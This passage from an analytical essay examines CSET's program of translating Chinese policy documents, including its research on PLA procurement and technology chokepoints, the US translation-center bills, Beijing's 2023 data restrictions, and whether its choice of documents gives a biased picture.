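Other translations are about people. One is a Ministry of Science and Technology plan for attracting foreign scientists, professors and entrepreneurs, under which Chinese companies, universities and institutes apply on behalf of the foreigners they hope to hire. CSET has also translated biographies of the members of a government AI advisory committee and the announcement of a ministry expert group on AI. It added what it could find in public sources about each member of the expert group, so an analyst can more easily look up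 who advises the ministry.

The documents on military-civil fusion, such as the local government plan and the defense science agency's research guidelines, are more specific than the national plans. The guidelines, for example, identify several emerging technologies that interest the Chinese military.

CSET also translates white papers on the AI industry. Of the seven in its 2023 Snapshot, six come wholly or partly from two think tanks under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Not all of them simply promote AI. The one on "trustworthy" AI, which JD's think tank co-wrote, recommends more legislation, commercial insurance for AI and a cautious approach to research on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most tasks).

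AI rules and standards have become a larger part of the public collection in recent years. They include the generative AI safety standards and draft measures on ethics reviews for AI. Many are drafts, which show what regulators are considering.

The Russian set is much smaller, but it had enough AI policies for CSET to give them their own Snapshot in December 2022. The Israeli cabinet decision on screening foreign investment is the only Israeli document that CSET mentions in its annual reports. Neither that decision nor the rare earth notice has much to do with AI, so "documents on AI" is too narrow a description of what the program now translates.

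### Three research projects

In 2023, CSET divided its research into five lines. "Peer-Watch", the line that depends most openly on translation, covers how countries such as China build up their technology at home and acquire it from abroad. CSET says this work examines "legal, illegal, and extra-legal mechanisms" by studying budgets, investments, patents and talent recruitment. Chinese officials write about most of these subjects in Chinese, for other Chinese officials. Three projects on Murphy's list of publications show how CSET's researchers used that material.

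In its account of its first three years, CSET says translations powered its research on China's public-private guidance funds, as well as its work on government budgets, talent programs and the foreign technologies China wants. CSET says its main report on the funds draws "exclusively on Chinese-language sources". Its researchers concluded that the funds were putting massive amounts of capital into emerging technologies, including AI. Relying on Chinese sources is a strength because they come close to how officials describe the funds to each other. But readers who don't know Chinese can check the report only where CSET has published the underlying documents in English.

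*Harnessed Lightning* examined 343 contracts for AI-related equipment, selected from more than 66,000 procurement records that units of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) and state-owned defense companies published in 2020. The contracts showed what the PLA was buying and from whom, whereas earlier research on Chinese military AI had usually relied on what officers hoped to do with it.

The purchases were mostly for intelligence analysis, predicting when equipment will need repairs, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition in autonomous vehicles. According to CSET, about 1.9 percent of the public PLA contracts awarded between April and November 2020 involved AI or autonomy. The 343 contracts are only about 0.5 percent of the 66,000 records, so the 1.9 percent must be a share of a smaller total, presumably because many of the records were not contract awards. CSET estimated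 that the PLA probably spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, a figure it called a floor.

The finding with the clearest use for policy concerned the suppliers, and export control officials would not have learned it from a national strategy. CSET identified 273 suppliers, mostly private companies founded after 2010, and only 8 percent were on US export control and sanctions lists. Some made a business of buying foreign data or components and reselling them to sanctioned defense companies and military units.

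The method's weakness is that the PLA decides which contracts to publish. Secret purchases are missing, and they may differ from the public ones in kind as well as in number. CSET posted the raw contract data on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data, so other researchers can at least repeat the analysis. CSET's McFaul, Bresnick and Chou returned to the subject in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), which covers how the PLA uses civilian AI.

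China's leaders often complain that others control its "key and core technologies", but official documents rarely name the technologies or who controls them. The 2018 newspaper series behind *Chokepoints* did so for 35 technologies, but few people who don't read Chinese noticed it. CSET first translated a short Education Ministry summary of the series, *35 Key "Stranglehold" Technologies*, which uses an exchange rate from May 2021. The full study, *Chokepoints*, came out a year later, with "chokepoint" replacing "stranglehold".

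The series, published in the Chinese government's own newspaper, described China's dependence on foreign technology and the reasons for it. The worst dependencies were on high-end electronic components and special steel alloys, markets dominated by one or a handful of companies, all based in the United States or other democracies. According to CSET's summary of the articles, many Chinese companies bought foreign parts because they doubted the quality of domestic ones, even when Beijing's industrial policy favored domestic parts. Chinese universities also made breakthroughs that never reached the market. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the idea that Chinese companies act as a disciplined national team.

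*Chokepoints* also reuses earlier CSET translations, quoting Xi's September 2020 speech to scientists and the 2016 innovation strategy in its introduction. Still, the series reflects one newspaper's view in 2018. A state-run newspaper has reasons to publicize weaknesses, such as encouraging more spending on research, and some of the 35 gaps have probably narrowed since.

### The translation center bill

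Representatives Joaquin Castro, Mike Gallagher, Bill Keating and Brian Fitzpatrick, two Democrats and two Republicans, introduced the bill that CSET called a vindication of its model on 28 July 2021. The bill would have put the State Department in charge of a center to translate and explain documents from China, Russia and other countries and post them on a public website. The announcement from Castro's office, *Congressman Castro Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Create China and Russian Translation and Analysis Center* (2021), makes a case much like CSET's but does not mention CSET. In it, a supporter cites the Cold War's Foreign Broadcast Information Service as the precedent. "Vindication" is fair if it means that legislators reached the same conclusion, but there is no sign that they got the idea from CSET.

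The planned center would have been far larger than CSET's program, with a yearly budget exceeding CSET's entire founding grant. The bill called for $80 million a year through 2026, according to Dawn's *US congressmen reach back into Cold War armoury to counter China*.

The House sent the bill to a subcommittee on 4 August 2021, and it got no further, according to LegiScan's *Open Translation and Analysis Center Authorization Act* (2021). The next year, the US-China Commission recommended a similar center and said other federally funded research centers should have to hand over the Chinese-language materials they collect for government projects. Castro and Gallagher tried again in April 2024, and Senator Tammy Baldwin sponsored a Senate version. Baldwin's bill went to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee the day she introduced it and did not move again before that Congress ended, according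 to LegiList's *Open Translation Center Authorization Act* (2024).

The second bill, the *Open Translation Center Act* (2024), addressed a problem CSET also has, which is that copyright keeps some translations off the public website. According to the copy in AGORA, ETO's archive of AI laws and policies, the center would have provided these translations free of charge to federal employees, members of Congress and their staff where possible, or could have given them summaries. CSET's unpublished translations normally reach far fewer people.

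Private groups did some of the work that Congress would not fund. The think tank CSIS started Interpret: China, a translation archive, in February 2022, and the Center for Strategic Translation released its first texts that November. The center's director, Tanner Greer, and a colleague complained in The National Interest that the American foreign policy community "still lacks" a program to publish strategically significant Chinese texts. CSET had more than 100 such translations on its website by then, but most were about technology. The new center also wanted speeches and essays on Party thinking in general.

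### China's data restrictions in 2023

Chinese officials also seem to have noticed CSET's research. In May 2023, The Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing had cut foreign access to Chinese databases at least partly because reports by American think tanks alarmed senior officials. The newspaper named CSET and the Center for a New American Security, according to Bloomberg's *China Limits Data After US Research Spurred Alarm, WSJ Says*. The CSET work that reportedly caught Beijing's attention included research on how China finds and recruits talent abroad, and *Silicon Twist* (June 2022), on the Chinese military's access to American-designed AI chips. Like *Harnessed Lightning*, *Silicon Twist* relied on thousands of purchasing records. It also suggested ways for Washington to cut off the supply of chips.

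China's internet regulator told data providers in March to limit foreign access to sensitive information such as patents and statistics, according to the Journal. Universities lost access to parts of the China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the main database of Chinese academic work. From April, Qichacha, a database of company records, required a Chinese phone number. According to The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023), this made it hard to verify many US government reports that had cited Qichacha.

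CSET confirmed that it had lost some access. In CSET's *U.S. Think Tank Reports Prompted Beijing to Put a Lid on Chinese Data*, its external affairs director, Lynne Weil, called the change "a loss for the research community" and said it would not stop CSET's work. She told The Wall Street Journal that CSET did not know what had caused it.

The Journal's explanation is plausible but rests on unnamed people, and even they said the think tanks were only part of the cause. There were already other pressures to restrict data. IAPP's *Leading Chinese financial data provider restricts offshore access* reports that Wind Information, a large financial data company, told foreign customers at the end of 2022 that it would restrict some data, after a request from the regulator and the start of new data rules that September. *Silicon Twist* had appeared only about three months before those rules took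 effect, a short time for a report to inspire a national regulation. The think tank reports may have had more influence on which databases Beijing worried about than on whether it tightened control at all.

Shrinking access to Chinese sources has probably hurt the translation program less than the research it supports. Ministries still post their plans and rules on public websites because they want Chinese officials and companies to follow them, and CSET has continued to translate such documents. Procurement records, theses and company data are easier to hide. If those sources keep shrinking, foreign researchers will depend more on documents that the Chinese government is willing to make public.

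### Does the choice of documents distort the picture?

A collection can mislead even if every translation in it is accurate. Someone who reads 200 Chinese documents about military technology and industrial policy may come to think that China's government cares about little else. In an essay for Time criticizing the data restrictions, CSET staff warned more generally about policymakers who pick a narrow set of data to support a conclusion. Their example was the aluminum tubes used to help make the case for invading Iraq.

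The most relevant research is on Interpret: China. *The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)*, by Saihong Li and others, was published online in the translation journal *Babel* in 2026. It used computer analysis of word patterns and close reading to compare 335 Chinese texts in the archive with their English versions. The study found that the archive mostly presents China in terms of security competition and economic development, with bursts of attention to Taiwan and military tension. Systematic differences between the Chinese and the English mattered less than how the institution selects and frames its texts, which the study calls "translation-as-curation".

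The study did not examine CSET. Its evidence about Interpret: China is also limited, because texts that CSIS had already chosen show what the archive emphasizes much better than what it leaves out. A security focus might come from the editors, from Chinese writers preoccupied with security, or from both.

CSIS does publish its reasons for choosing documents. It says on its project page that its team works with subject experts and considers who wrote and published a text, how widely others cite it, whether it shows the range of debate, whether it gives the official line or a new argument that might affect policy, and whether it is meant as a signal. An advisory board of 23 people supports the project. The 2024 translation center bill had its own test for choosing documents.

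| | Who proposes documents | Public test for choosing them | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | CSET analysts and outsiders who send requests | "significant" documents on AI | mainly technology and security |
| Interpret: China | CSIS team with subject experts | author, influence, range of debate, official or new argument, signaling | China in general |
| Open Translation Center (2024 bill, not enacted) | the center's own staff, with expert input | importance to policymakers, journalists, academics and the public | politics, military, business, science, culture |

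An advantage of CSET's approach is that each request comes from someone who needs the document, and outsiders can ask for things that CSET's staff would not have considered. But most people who know about the form probably already work on China, technology or security, so their requests may reinforce CSET's interests more than they widen them. The *Babel* study suggests that CSIS's criteria do not guarantee balance either, but they allow outsiders to ask whether CSIS follows them, and CSET offers nothing comparable.

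CSET's public collection looks weakest in the range of debate it covers. Copyright makes it easier to publish translations of government documents than of essays by scholars or journalists, and even the white papers come mostly from one ministry's think tanks. Readers will learn much more about what Chinese officials plan than about who in China disagrees with those plans.

CSET's selection is biased toward subjects that interest a rival government, not toward documents that make China look frightening. Both strengths and weaknesses in Chinese technology interest such a government, while Chinese work on pensions or rural schools mostly does not. *Chokepoints* describes a country short of parts it cannot make, and *Harnessed Lightning* found that AI was a small fraction of what the PLA bought. CSET is open about being a center for security and technology, and this bias does little harm to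 readers who remember that.

CSET's best defense against criticism is that it usually publishes full texts with links to the Chinese originals. Readers can check whether an alarming sentence is typical of a document, and those who know Chinese can challenge the wording, as readers did with Xi's *Qiushi* speech. This is a good answer to charges of quoting out of context or mistranslating, but it helps less with questions about selection, because readers can't see which documents were left out. By the end of 2023, CSET had made 318 translations that were not on its public website. A list of their titles would give outsiders a much better idea of what CSET chooses to translate, and copyright should not prevent CSET from publishing one.
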